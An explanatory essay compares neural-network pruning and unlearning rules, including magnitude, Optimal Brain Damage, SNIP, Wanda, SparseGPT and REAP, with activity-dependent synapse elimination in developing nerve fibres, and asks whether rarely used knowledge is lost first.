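# Does rarely used knowledge disappear first when a neural network is pruned or unlearned?

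## Pruning, unlearning and what "rarely used" can mean

A large language model learns from text in which some facts appear far more often than others. The text may say many thousands of times that Paris is the capital of France, but give the birthplace of a minor nineteenth-century surveyor only once, in a digitised obituary. The finished model can contain both facts. Engineers then often alter the model to make it smaller (pruning) or to make it forget something (unlearning), and both operations can remove knowledge that nobody meant to remove. A natural guess is that the model will lose the surveyor's birthplace before it loses the capital of France. Something similar happens in developing nerve fibres, whose branches compete through their activity and disappear if they lose, a rule that biologists sum up as "use it or lose it". Whether the rule also holds for neural networks depends a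 good deal on what "used" and "lost" mean there.

### Weights, activations and the two operations

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers set by training, and they normally stay fixed once training ends. A language model has billions of them. The network's activations are the numbers it computes for each input. A fact usually depends on many weights, rather than being stored in one place like a value in a spreadsheet cell. Because each weight also contributes to many facts, removing anything tends to have side effects.

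Pruning removes weights, or larger parts such as neurons, attention heads (components that carry information from one position in a text to another) or whole layers. The usual procedure scores each part for importance and deletes those with the lowest scores. In magnitude pruning, the simplest version, the score is the absolute value of the weight. Deleting a weight means setting it to zero, and the share of weights set to zero is the network's sparsity. Many newer scoring rules also need calibration data, a small sample of text that engineers run through the model to measure which parts matter. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, note that pruning can remove 50–60% of a language model's weights without retraining, and that the outcome may depend on as few as 128 to 256 sequences of text.

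Pruning reduces the computing resources a model needs, which is especially useful for mixture-of-experts models. These contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or fragment of a word) to only a few of them. *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) prunes four such models, which have 26–35 billion parameters but use only 3–4 billion for any one token. They therefore take little computation to run for their size, but a lot of memory to store. Deleting a quarter of the experts removes over a fifth of the parameters.

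Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, without retraining it from the start. In the usual set-up (*ConceptGuard*, 2026), the developer supplies a forget set, whose influence the procedure should minimise, and a retain set, on which the model should still perform well. Early work responded to privacy law and the European "right to be forgotten". In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) list later uses, including removing copyrighted books and knowledge that could help someone develop biological or chemical weapons. Such dangerous knowledge often enters through web-scale training data, which developers can filter only in part, and attackers can get around a model's trained refusals. Removing the knowledge itself therefore looks attractive, but it is not a complete remedy, because harmful capabilities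 can also emerge from benign knowledge (*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, 2025).

People who compress models want to know which knowledge is lost first because the usual tests may not reveal it. A pruned model can keep its average score but lose knowledge of a small language or a rare diagnosis. People who remove hazardous knowledge want it to be easy to remove, but they also worry about collateral damage, the loss of knowledge that should have been kept.

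### Four meanings of "rarely used"

The most familiar meaning of "rarely used" is rare in the training data. Even this meaning is loose, and Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, found no agreed definition of the "long tail", the facts, languages and cases that each occur seldom. They treat low frequency as necessary but not sufficient for belonging to the tail, which they sort by language, culture, specialist domain and time. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured training frequency by counting the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, for instance Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to above 55% on those with about ten thousand. The team also trained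 a smaller model twice, once without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Removing them reduced accuracy sharply on questions that had had many such documents but hardly at all on those that had had few, because the model had mostly failed on the rare questions even with the documents.

That last result can mislead anyone testing the "use it or lose it" idea, because models never learn many rare facts in the first place. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound on the error rate for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong right after that training. A pruned model cannot lose knowledge that the original did not have, so a fair test counts only the questions that the model answered correctly beforehand.

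Knowledge can also be rare in the calibration data, which consists of a few hundred passages that somebody chose. Choosing different passages can change this kind of rarity, whereas training frequency is fixed by the time pruning begins.

Rarity can also be measured inside the network by a part's activation rate, which is how often the part is active on a given body of text. The rate depends on the text, so a part that is idle on English news may be constantly active on Python. The rule that Rasymas and Kvedaras used averages an expert's contribution over only the tokens that reach it, so an expert with a low activation rate can still score high. An expert that no calibration token reaches scores zero and is pruned first.

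Finally, "rarely used" can mean that users rarely ask about something. No pruning rule can account for this unless the calibration data reflect users' requests. If a hospital queried a model about one uncommon disease every day, a rule calibrated on general web pages would prune the model the same way as if nobody ever asked about that disease.

Computer code can count as rarely used in one sense but not in others. It is common in training data, making up 17% of the tokens in the training mix of Meta's Llama 3 models, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That is about twice the share of all non-English text. Code also seems to be in demand among users, judging by a rival service. Coding was the top use of Anthropic's Claude.ai in February 2026, at 35%, according to The Decoder. But a common default for calibration is C4, a filtered crawl of English web pages whose makers wanted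 only natural language. They removed every document containing a curly bracket, as *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) records, and so excluded a great deal of code.

Xu, Xing and colleagues pruned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to 60% sparsity with SparseGPT, a rule that relies on calibration data. With C4 as the calibration sample, the model kept 60.7% of its original performance on general word prediction and trivia, but only 0.4% on programming tasks. When they drew the same number of sequences evenly from general text, commonsense questions, code and mathematics, the model kept 52.3% on programming and lost almost nothing further on the general tasks. Programming ability therefore depended heavily on the sample, even though code is common in training and in heavy demand. The sample does not explain everything, though. Magnitude pruning, which uses no calibration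 text, left only 1.2% of the programming performance and 14.5% of the general performance at the same sparsity.

### The argument under test

Spelled out, the case for expecting rare knowledge to go first runs as follows.

1. Developing nerve fibres lose their less active connections.
2. Pruning rules also remove what is little used.
3. Rare knowledge depends on the parts that these rules remove.
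4. Unlearning acts in the same way.
5. What pruning or unlearning removes is gone.

If all five hold, rarely used knowledge disappears first, but the meaning of "used" changes over the course of the argument. In the nerve fibre it refers to electrical activity, in a pruning rule to a score that may or may not involve activity, and in discussions of rare knowledge usually to how often something appeared in training. The argument works only if these measures agree, and for code they did not.

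*Local and global predictors of synapse elimination during motor learning* reviews evidence suggesting that inactive synapses disappear only when other inputs to the same target cell are active. When all the inputs are silenced, elimination slows or stops. A comparison between brains and neural networks should therefore look for competition between connections rather than disuse alone.

Premise 3 has a plausible mechanism. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) examines loss curvature, which describes how sharply a model's error curves upward as its weights move in a given direction. Directions with high curvature across a large body of text matter for many examples. Others are flat on average but may be sharply curved for a few examples. A pruning rule that relied on the average would treat these flat directions as dispensable, and the model would do worse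 on those few examples. The paper also warns against equating uncommon directions with memorised trivia, since some could carry precise and sophisticated structure.

Premise 4 looks weaker from the start. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes pruning, which removes parameters to compress a network and does not selectively target knowledge, from unlearning, whose whole purpose is selective removal. The person who runs an unlearning procedure chooses the target, which may be something as well known as Paris. Rarity can still matter, because some targets may be easier to remove than others and collateral damage may be uneven.

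A diagram by Triantafillou and colleagues illustrates the first possibility. A model has learned to classify shapes, and the forget set contains two circles and a star. A model retrained without those three examples still classifies the two circles correctly, because many other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong. They call this goal "untraining", which means removing what particular examples contributed. They reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept behind the examples, so the model would also lose the ability to classify circles, however common they are. The diagram is not an experiment, but it shows that whether the rare item disappears first can depend on which goal a developer is pursuing.

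Knowledge that seems lost after pruning may still be recoverable. In one example from *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), a language model was asked when the Azores were discovered. It answered "Around 1427" before pruning and "the 15th century" afterward, which the test marked as wrong. Yet the first token of the original answer still ranked third among the pruned model's candidates, and the model picked the right date from a multiple-choice list. The paper calls this demotion: a correct answer is no longer the top-ranked output but can still be recovered. For unlearning, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes removal from "behavioral suppression", which blocks an output but may leave the underlying influence in place.

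### Two explanations for the same order of loss

Suppose an experiment finds that pruning has wiped out the surveyor's birthplace and left Paris intact. Two different things could have happened.

The rare fact may have gone first because the pruning rule selected the weights it depended on. This explanation, selective removal, resembles the nerve fibre case. The other explanation, unequal fragility, is that the rare fact tolerates less damage than other facts, so it can be lost first even when the damage is spread evenly over the network.

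Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, worked out a formal version of unequal fragility for classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories. Write *R*(*a*) for the extra error, measured by the training loss, that pruning causes on a group of examples *a*, and *d* for the distance that pruning moves the weights, taken together, from their trained values. Then, leaving out smaller terms,

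*R*(*a*) ≤ *g*ₐ · *d* + ½ · *λ*ₐ · *d*²

Here *g*ₐ is the size of the group's gradient, or how steep its error is at the trained weights, and *λ*ₐ is the largest curvature of that error. Beyond the distance *d* itself, the bound does not depend on which weights changed. Since *d* is the same for every group, the bound differs between groups only because of *g*ₐ and *λ*ₐ.

Smaller groups tend to have larger gradients. With two groups, training stops where their pulls on the weights cancel out. Each pull is the group's gradient multiplied by its number of examples, so a group with a tenth as many examples must have a gradient ten times as large. A larger gradient raises the upper limit on the harm from pruning, though the group may still be unharmed. A network could therefore lose its rare cases first even if the pruning rule treats all weights alike.

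A simple way to separate the explanations is to remove parts at random. If rare knowledge still goes first, selection cannot be the cause. For a fair comparison, random and targeted removal should do similar overall damage to the model, as well as remove the same number of parts. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) compares the two methods on attention heads in GPT-2-XL, an older language model, and counts how many memorised passages the model can still reproduce. In one setting, 330 passages survived random removal and 473 survived targeted removal. However, random removal also badly damaged the model as a whole, and in a companion test its accuracy at completing passages fell from 0.61 to 0.20. The greater loss of memorised passages may therefore reflect this general damage.

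Both explanations can be true of the same model. Rasymas and Kvedaras deleted a quarter of the experts in each of their models, using English calibration data. The deleted experts had handled 20.2% of the routing for Lithuanian text but only 13.6% for English, so the removal was selective. In three of the four models, each additional percentage point of Lithuanian routing lost was associated with a drop of about 1.85 points in Lithuanian reading comprehension, while lost English routing was associated with no measurable drop in English. That looks like unequal fragility, though the evidence is correlational. Switching to Lithuanian calibration data cut the average gap between the two languages' losses from 23.5 points to 3.0. The remaining gap persisted even when they counted only questions that the unpruned model had answered correctly in both languages.

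## The "use it or lose it" rule in developing nerve fibres

The first premise, that developing nerve fibres lose their less active connections, covers only part of what biologists call pruning. A neuron sends signals along a fibre, its axon, whose branches end in synapses, the contact points with other cells. Young animals grow more branches and synapses than they keep, and some of the surplus branches are long and reach the wrong part of the nervous system. Early in life, for instance, neurons in both the visual and the motor cortex have branches to the spinal cord and to the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain. The visual neurons later lose their spinal branches, and the motor neurons lose those to the superior colliculus. This large-scale pruning follows a fixed plan, so biologists call it "stereotyped". Hormones, growth factors and guidance molecules (proteins that steer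 growing axons) mainly control it, and activity appears to matter little. In fruit flies, the hormone ecdysone triggers this pruning during metamorphosis.

The "use it or lose it" rule applies to small-scale pruning. Once several axons have reached the right target, their fine end branches compete for space on it. Two standard examples are the junctions between nerve and muscle and the climbing fibres of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement.

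### From several axons to one

In a newborn mammal, several motor neurons usually contact each muscle fibre at the same small patch, the neuromuscular junction, but in an adult only one does. *Reversing the Outcome of Synapse Elimination at Developing Neuromuscular Junctions In Vivo* (Turney and Lichtman, 2012) reports that in a mouse neck muscle, about half the junctions still have more than one axon at one week of age, nearly always two. By two weeks, fewer than one in a thousand do. The losing axon withdraws from its contact sites gradually, whereas a cut axon falls apart suddenly. Its remaining synapses weaken as it withdraws, and the other axon spreads onto many of the vacated sites. A single neuron supplies many muscle fibres and loses its branches to them at different times, so events at each junction probably determine which axon remains there.

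To test whether the axons compete, Turney and Lichtman used a laser to destroy the stronger axon at 14 junctions in week-old mice. The remaining axons occupied 12% of their junctions on average, and most would normally have disappeared. Instead, all 14 expanded, and nearly all filled the whole junction within a day, including two that had started with about 1% of it. At another 18 junctions, the laser destroyed the stronger axon after the weaker one had withdrawn completely, and 10 of the withdrawn axons grew back. A weak connection therefore disappears because it has a stronger neighbour, and the loss can sometimes be reversed.

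Climbing fibres are axons that run from the brainstem to the Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum. Kano and Watanabe (2019) describe how these fibres compete in mice in *Developmental synapse remodeling in the cerebellum and visual thalamus*. At first, each Purkinje cell receives more than five climbing fibres of similar strength. Between about the third and seventh days after birth, one becomes stronger than the rest. From about day 9, this fibre spreads onto the cell's growing dendrites, the branches that receive input, while the weaker fibres remain on the cell body. The synapses on the cell body disappear in two waves, from about day 7 to 11 and from about day 12 to 17. The second wave also depends on other axons, the parallel fibres, forming synapses on the dendrites. By the end of the third week, most Purkinje cells have a single climbing fibre.

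The pattern of activity matters as well as the amount. Kano and Watanabe describe an experiment in which researchers gave young rats harmaline, a drug that makes the neurons that give rise to climbing fibres fire together, from day 9 to day 12 only. The rats' Purkinje cells still had several climbing fibres each as late as day 87. The fibres were active throughout, but probably none could gain an advantage because they all fired in unison.

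### Closing one eye or both

The classic evidence for competition comes from vision. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel stitched one eye of newborn kittens shut, which blocked the sight of shapes but let some light through. *Critical Periods in Vision Revisited* (Mitchell and Maurer, 2022) reports that in a normal cat, 84% of the cells Hubel and Wiesel recorded in the primary visual cortex respond to either eye. After early closure of one eye, very few cells responded to the closed eye. Three months of closure had no such effect on an adult cat.

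In monkeys, axons carrying signals from the two eyes normally end in alternating bands in the cortex, each about half a millimetre wide. *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment* (Wiesel, 1981) reports that when one eye had been closed, the open eye's bands widened and the closed eye's bands shrank to thin strips. The cells that relay signals from the closed eye to the cortex still responded normally, so the fault lay in their connections with the cortex. If the experimenters opened the closed eye at three weeks of age and closed the other, the shrunken bands expanded again and nearly all the cortical cells switched to the eye that had been closed first. The same swap at one year had no effect.

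Closing both eyes did much less harm to each eye's connections than closing one eye did to the closed eye's connections. It left cortical cells less responsive than usual and abnormal in other ways, but far more responsive than cells deprived of one eye were to that eye. Disuse alone should have done at least as much harm with both eyes closed, so Mitchell and Maurer rule it out as the explanation. A closed eye loses most of its connections when the other eye is open and can take them over.

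Competition does not explain every effect of deprivation, though. Mitchell and Maurer find that in people who had cataracts early in life, deprivation of one eye harms basic abilities such as sharpness of vision more than deprivation of both, as competition would predict. On harder tasks, such as seeing the overall direction of many moving dots, deprivation of both eyes does more harm. These tasks probably depend on later visual areas, where a lack of input seems to matter more than unequal competition between the eyes.

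A similar contrast appears within a single neuromuscular junction. Balice-Gordon and Lichtman (1994), in *Long-Term Synapse Loss Induced by Focal Blockade of Postsynaptic Receptors*, used a snake toxin to stop the muscle's receptors from responding to the nerve. When they blocked a small region of a junction, the synapses there disappeared and did not return for a long time. But none disappeared when they blocked the whole junction, so inactive synapses were lost only when active ones remained nearby.

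Overall activity mainly affects the pace of elimination. *Terminal Schwann cell and vacant site mediated synapse elimination*, a modelling study, cites an experiment in which stimulating the nerves of week-old rats for several hours a day sped up elimination. Within two to four days, the share of muscle fibres with more than one axon fell from about 85% to about 50%. In the study's own simulations, a highly active axon was more likely to win and made elimination faster. The speed-up was much weaker when two axons were equally active, and elimination slowed down when more than two were.

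### When silent terminals win

The evidence so far suggests that an axon must be more active than its competitors, rather than just active, to keep its connection. Some experiments support this. In *Genetic evidence that relative synaptic efficacy biases the outcome of synaptic competition*, Buffelli, Burgess and colleagues (2003) used a genetic method to inhibit transmission from one of two axons connected to the same target cell. The axon with stronger transmission had a strong advantage.

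Other experiments have found the opposite. Callaway, Soha and Van Essen (1987), in *Competition favouring inactive over active motor neurons during synapse elimination*, silenced a small fraction of the neurons supplying a calf muscle in newborn rabbits for four days. They measured the force of the twitch each neuron could produce, which reflects how many muscle fibres it supplies. The silenced neurons had kept more connections than their active counterparts in control experiments. A follow-up, *Differential loss of neuromuscular connections according to activity level and spinal position* (1989), reported an effect of more than 50%. The difference persisted after the silenced neurons had recovered and each muscle fibre had only one axon left, so silencing them had not merely delayed the loss of connections. The effect may serve a purpose, since in adult muscles the neurons that are hardest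 to activate tend to supply the most fibres.

These results need not contradict each other. Callaway and colleagues stopped the neurons' impulses, whereas Buffelli and colleagues interfered with transmission at the synapse. A neuron's firing and its effect on the target could influence the competition between axons in different ways. Even so, no one could have predicted what would happen to an axon from its inactivity alone.

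Axons can also displace one another when none of them is active. Ribchester (2015), in *Some reminiscences on studies of age-dependent and activity-dependent degeneration*, recalls an experiment with Ellen Costanzo and Jacqueline Barry on adult rats. They crushed one of the two nerves supplying a small foot muscle, and axons from the other nerve took over almost all of its muscle fibres. Before the crushed axons grew back, the team blocked impulses in both nerves and also blocked the muscle's receptors, so neither nerve could activate the muscle. Two weeks later, the returning axons shared about 13% of the muscle fibres with the other nerve and had completely displaced its axons from another 4%. This was repair after an injury, which may differ from normal development. Ribchester concludes that activity is strongly influential but "not decisive".

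Premise 1 therefore holds only in a narrower form. When several axons compete for a target, the one that drives it less effectively often loses. But "use it or lose it" doesn't reliably predict the outcome, because complete silence can protect an axon, and growth factors or other influences can determine which axon wins.

### How losing synapses are removed

Researchers know only some of the signals involved. In *Tumor necrosis factor alpha mediates neuromuscular synapse elimination*, two motor neurons contacted the same muscle cell in a dish. When pulses of light activated one neuron, the other's axon gradually retracted. The paper identifies TNF-alpha, a protein better known from inflammation, as a signal in this process. Other researchers have proposed that winning synapses send "punishment signals" to losing ones, a hypothesis that *Activity-dependent synaptic competition and dendrite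 pruning in developing mitral cells* discusses. The losing synapses may respond through JAK2, an enzyme that helps eliminate inactive synapses in part of the cortex, according to *Neural cell competition sculpting brain from cradle to grave*.

Glial cells, the non-neuronal cells of the nervous system, help remove surplus connections. *Glial regulation of critical period plasticity* describes how immune cells called microglia engulf synapses in the visual thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes to the cortex. Neuronal activity drives this process. Complement proteins, which also help the immune system attack microbes, take part. Mice lacking the complement proteins C1q, C3 or C4 keep more excitatory synapses there, according to *Emerging Roles of Complement in Psychiatric Disorders*. Microglia seem to work differently in the cerebellum, where they help inhibitory synapses on Purkinje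 cells mature, which allows surplus climbing fibres to disappear. Kano and Watanabe report that researchers found no sign of microglia engulfing these fibres. At the neuromuscular junction, glial cells take up the material that a withdrawing axon sheds.

### From activity to connection strength

Activity often changes a synapse's strength, and the weakened synapse disappears later. Recent work described in *Molecular and Cellular Mechanisms of Synaptogenesis and Synaptic Refinement* suggests that synapses are especially likely to be lost after long-term depression, a lasting loss of strength, unless activity at neighbouring synapses protects them. This link is relevant to artificial networks because many of their pruning rules are based on a connection's strength and don't measure its activity.

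*Synaptic pruning in development: a computational account* (Chechik, Meilijson and Ruppin, 1998) models why a brain might grow too many synapses and then delete the weak ones. The model is an associative memory, a network that stores patterns of active and inactive neurons and can recover a whole pattern from a damaged version. Each stored pattern strengthens the connection between two neurons if they are in the same state and weakens it if they are in different states. After many patterns, the connection strengths form a bell curve centred on zero, and the negative connections are inhibitory.

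Recall works when the signal from the wanted pattern is large enough compared with the noise from all the others. Deleting connections multiplies this signal-to-noise ratio by a factor *ρ*, the correlation between the strengths before and after deletion. For simple deletion, which leaves the surviving strengths *w* unchanged, it comes to

*ρ* = √(sum of *w*² over the surviving connections ÷ sum of *w*² over all the original connections)

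If the network loses a random half of its connections, the remaining connections hold about half of the total squared strength, and the ratio falls to 71% of its original value. If it loses the half closest to zero, the remaining connections hold about 93% of the squared strength, and the ratio falls only to 96%. Removing four-fifths of the connections lowers the ratio to 45% if they are chosen at random and to 81% if they are the ones closest to zero.

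This also explains why overgrowth could be worthwhile. A network that never grew the extra connections performs the same as one that lost them at random, because in neither case does learning determine which connections are kept. If a brain can maintain only a certain number of synapses in adulthood, it will remember more by growing too many and then deleting the weakest. Deletion never improves recall in this model, since *ρ* cannot exceed 1, but it saves resources with only a small loss of memory. Magnitude pruning applies the same rule to artificial neural networks.

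The model does not show that rare memories depend on weak connections, because its basic form stores every pattern once and at equal strength. If it stored more frequent patterns more strongly, with no single pattern dominating the network, deletion would reduce the signal-to-noise ratio of strong and weak memories by about the same factor. Although the rule removes weak connections, the weak memories would fail first because they started closer to the point where recall breaks down, not because they relied more on those connections.

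### What an artificial rule would have to share

The biology could predict what an artificial network loses only if the network's pruning rule resembled the process in nerve fibres in at least four ways.

- Connections would have to compete for the same target. In the laser experiment, a weak axon survived once its stronger neighbour had gone. A rule that deletes every weight below a fixed cut-off would delete the weak one either way.
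- The rule would need local signals of activity, so that it could compare each connection with others on the same target. A connection's average activity over a body of text would not be enough, because the eye-closure experiments show that the same inactivity can have different results depending on what the competitors are doing.
- Removal would have to be gradual. An axon weakens and withdraws over days, and the contest can still turn in its favour during that time. Setting half of a network's weights to zero in one step leaves no such opportunity.
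- Learning would have to continue during removal, because the surviving axons expand and take over the vacated sites. If engineers prune a language model and leave its remaining weights as they were, nothing takes over the work of the deleted ones.

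## What pruning rules measure

The second premise is that pruning rules, like developing nerve fibres, remove what is little used. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (Han, Tran and colleagues, 2015) likens its method to the pruning of "little-used connections" in a child's brain. But the method doesn't measure use. It trains a network, deletes the weights with small absolute values and retrains what is left. Other pruning rules do respond to activity, but some measure how often a connection is active, while others measure only what it contributes when it is active.

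### Weight size and training loss

Magnitude pruning scores each weight *w* by its absolute value, |*w*|. Han and colleagues set each layer's cut-off at a multiple of the standard deviation of that layer's weights. The score reflects how much an input could change the output, but not how often such an input occurs. *Wanda++* (2025) notes that the rule assumes inputs have similar magnitudes. Magnitude pruning would keep a large weight whose input is always zero, even though that weight has no effect on the output.

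Removing the smallest weights can still work well if the network keeps learning. Han and colleagues alternated pruning and retraining on AlexNet, an image classifier, and cut its weights from 61 million to 6.7 million without losing accuracy. Without retraining, they could remove only about half the connections before accuracy fell. Pruning in stages, with learning in between, resembles the withdrawal of an axon more closely than one-step pruning does, but it still keeps connections because their weights are large, regardless of how active they are.

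Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, reject the idea that a weight's size shows its importance. They define importance as the rise in training error that deleting the weight would cause. Measuring this directly would mean testing the network again for every weight, so they estimate it from the shape of the error. Once training has settled at a minimum, the slope of the error is zero, and the first term that matters is the curvature. The score is

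½ · *h* · *w*²

where *h* is the second derivative of the error with respect to the weight. They tried the rule on a network of about 2,600 parameters that read handwritten digits. Deleting parameters in this order raised the error much less than deleting them by magnitude. Random deletion did so badly that its curve would not fit on the same graph.

Activity enters the score through *h*. For a single example,

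*h* = *c* · *z*²

where *z* is the activity of the unit that sends the signal, and *c* describes how sharply the error curves with the total input to the unit that receives it. If the sending unit is silent, *h* is zero for that example. Le Cun and colleagues then average *h* over the training set. A connection scores highly if it often carries strong signals to a unit on which the error depends.

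Their estimate treats each deletion separately, although one weight may be able to compensate for the loss of another. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork (1992) account for these interactions and report that magnitude-based rules and Optimal Brain Damage "often remove the wrong weights".

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, score connections before training begins. They attach an imaginary switch to each weight, with 1 for on and 0 for off, and calculate how quickly the loss *L* would change if the switch moved slightly away from 1. This comes to the size of the weight multiplied by its gradient, a step that *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) sets out:

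|*w* · ∂*L*/∂*w*|

For each example, the gradient is the sending unit's activity multiplied by an error signal from the receiving unit, so a connection again contributes nothing when its sending unit is silent. SNIP averages the gradient before taking its absolute value, so positive and negative contributions can cancel.

An untrained network has no knowledge to lose, so SNIP then measures how much the loss would respond to a connection rather than whether any knowledge depends on it. Applying the rule at the end of training would not help much either, because the average gradient is then close to zero for every weight. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) instead score and prune networks that have already learned from a large general collection of images, before training them on medical scans.

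### Why an average discounts rare cases

Optimal Brain Damage and SNIP both start from a loss averaged over many examples, and that average determines how much a rare case counts. Suppose the data contain several kinds of example, and that kind *k* makes up a share *p*ₖ of them and has an average loss of *L*ₖ. The overall loss is then

*L* = *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + …

If deleting a weight changes the loss on each kind by Δ*L*ₖ, the overall loss changes by

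Δ*L* = *p*₁Δ*L*₁ + *p*₂Δ*L*₂ + …

When the weight matters to only one rare kind, *r*, all the other terms are zero and

Δ*L* = *p*ᵣ · Δ*L*ᵣ

Suppose removing a weight harms the network on only one kind of example. If that kind makes up 0.1% of the data, only a thousandth of the harm appears in the average loss. The weight would have to help a thousand times as much on those examples to count as much as a weight that helps a little on every example. The same scaling applies to gradients and curvatures, because the derivative of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the derivatives. One method for removing memorised text from language models uses this effect in averaged curvature.

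A rule of this kind protects average performance, as its designers intended. But average performance can hold steady or improve while rare cases get worse. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) gives an example that involves no pruning. Small language models with larger vocabularies were worse at predicting the rarest 20,000 words, but their overall loss fell because they were better at predicting the 2,500 most frequent ones.

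What counts as rare depends on which data are averaged. Le Cun and colleagues used the whole training set, so the discount follows training frequency. Lee and colleagues used a single batch of 100 or 128 images. A class that makes up one image in a thousand would be missing from about 88% of random batches of 128, and in those cases it would have no influence on which connections survived.

### Activity on a calibration sample

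Wanda, a widely used rule for language models, measures activity directly. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, give the weight that connects input *j* to output *i* the score

|*w*ᵢⱼ| · ‖*X*ⱼ‖

Here ‖*X*ⱼ‖ is the norm of the input, the square root of the sum of its squared values over all calibration tokens. The rule needs only one pass of the sample through the model, without retraining or gradients.

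The norm in Wanda's score depends on how strong an input is as well as how often it is active, so *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) is only partly right that Wanda captures which weights are "both large and frequently used". An input that reaches 100 on one token and is zero elsewhere has the same norm as an input that equals 1 on all of 10,000 tokens. A few signals inside large language models are about 100 times larger than usual, which is part of why Sun and colleagues designed Wanda for these models.

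SparseGPT, the rule in the earlier experiment on programming ability, also allows for overlap between inputs. Its score is

*w*ᵢⱼ² ÷ [(*X*ᵀ*X* + *λI*)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

where *X* is the table of inputs, with one row for each token, *I* is the identity matrix and *λ* is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The denominator is large when other inputs carry nearly the same signal as input *j*. A busy but redundant connection can therefore score low, while a connection that is active when few others are keeps most of its score. Sun and colleagues show that if *λ* and the overlaps are left out, this formula becomes the square of Wanda's. They describe Wanda as a revival of Optimal Brain Damage that protects each output of a layer instead of the network's overall loss. Wanda therefore gives no extra credit to a signal because a mistake on that token would be costly.

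Wanda also resembles competition between axons, because it compares a weight only with the others that feed the same output, and removes the same share of each output's weights. Sun and colleagues found that this worked better than comparing weights across a whole layer in language models, but not in image classifiers. The resemblance is limited, because Wanda uses each input's total activity over the sample and not which inputs were active together.

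In mixture-of-experts models, the simplest activity rule would count the tokens that the router sends to each expert and prune the experts with the lowest counts. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, argue against this, because a count ignores how much an expert contributes to each token. Their rule, REAP, is the one that Rasymas and Kvedaras used in the Lithuanian experiment. It gives expert *j* the score

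*S*ⱼ = (1/*n*ⱼ) · Σ *g*ⱼ(*x*) · ‖*f*ⱼ(*x*)‖

where the sum runs over the *n*ⱼ calibration tokens *x* that reach the expert, *g*ⱼ(*x*) is the weight the router gives it, and ‖*f*ⱼ(*x*)‖ is the size of its output. Dividing by *n*ⱼ, and not by the total number of tokens, is a deliberate choice. Lasby and colleagues warn that an average over all tokens risks removing specialists that are seldom active but contribute a lot when they are. The choice of rule can matter enormously: when they removed half the experts from one large coding model, pruning by frequency destroyed nearly all its programming ability, while REAP preserved almost all of it.

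REAP is therefore designed not to penalize experts for being rarely used, but an expert that the sample never reaches still scores zero, and one that receives only a few unsuitable tokens may not score much higher. For example, if an expert matters mainly for Lithuanian but receives only stray English words from the sample, the router may give it little weight on those words, which would lower its score.

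### The same two weights under different rules

Suppose two weights feed the same output and one must be pruned. Weight A is 0.2, and its input is 1 on half of 10,000 calibration tokens. Weight B is 1.0, but its input is 1 on only ten of those tokens (0.1%). Both inputs are otherwise zero. A might help with a common grammatical pattern and B with an unusual surname.

The table gives their scores, assuming for Optimal Brain Damage and SNIP that the curvature *c* and the error signal *e* are the same on every token. The last row applies REAP's averaging to single weights.

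| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Weight removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 0.2 | 1.0 | A |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 0.01*c* | 0.0005*c* | B |
| SNIP | 0.1*e* | 0.001*e* | B |
| Wanda | 14.1 | 3.2 | B |
| Average over active tokens only | 0.2 | 1.0 | A |

Wanda's scores are 0.2 × √5,000 for A and 1.0 × √10 for B. To find where B would overtake A, let *p* be the share of tokens on which B is active. B wins when

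1.0 × √(10,000*p*) > 0.2 × √5,000

Squaring both sides gives 10,000*p* > 200, so B must be active on more than 2% of tokens. B is five times as large as A, and because of the square root, that is enough to offset being 25 times as rare. SNIP has no square root, so under its assumptions B would need to be active on more than 10% of tokens.

Optimal Brain Damage could still keep B, but only if the error curved more than 20 times as sharply on B's ten tokens as on A's. An average over active tokens keeps B without this condition, as long as B is active on at least one token in the sample. Otherwise, B scores zero and is pruned first. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would have about a 37% chance of including none of B's tokens.

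In real language models, by contrast, most of the inputs that carry a rare fact are also active for other reasons. Wanda measures how active each input is, not how often a particular combination of inputs occurs. Rare knowledge that depends on connections with highly active inputs could therefore survive Wanda, even though a weight like B would not.

### Does training make rarely used weights small?

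Premise 2 is therefore broadly true of Wanda and Optimal Brain Damage, and mostly false of REAP. Magnitude pruning is harder to classify. It kept B only because the example made B large, and training might not often produce a weight that is both large and rarely used. If rarely used weights usually ended up small, magnitude pruning would act like a rule based on activity, even though it doesn't measure activity.

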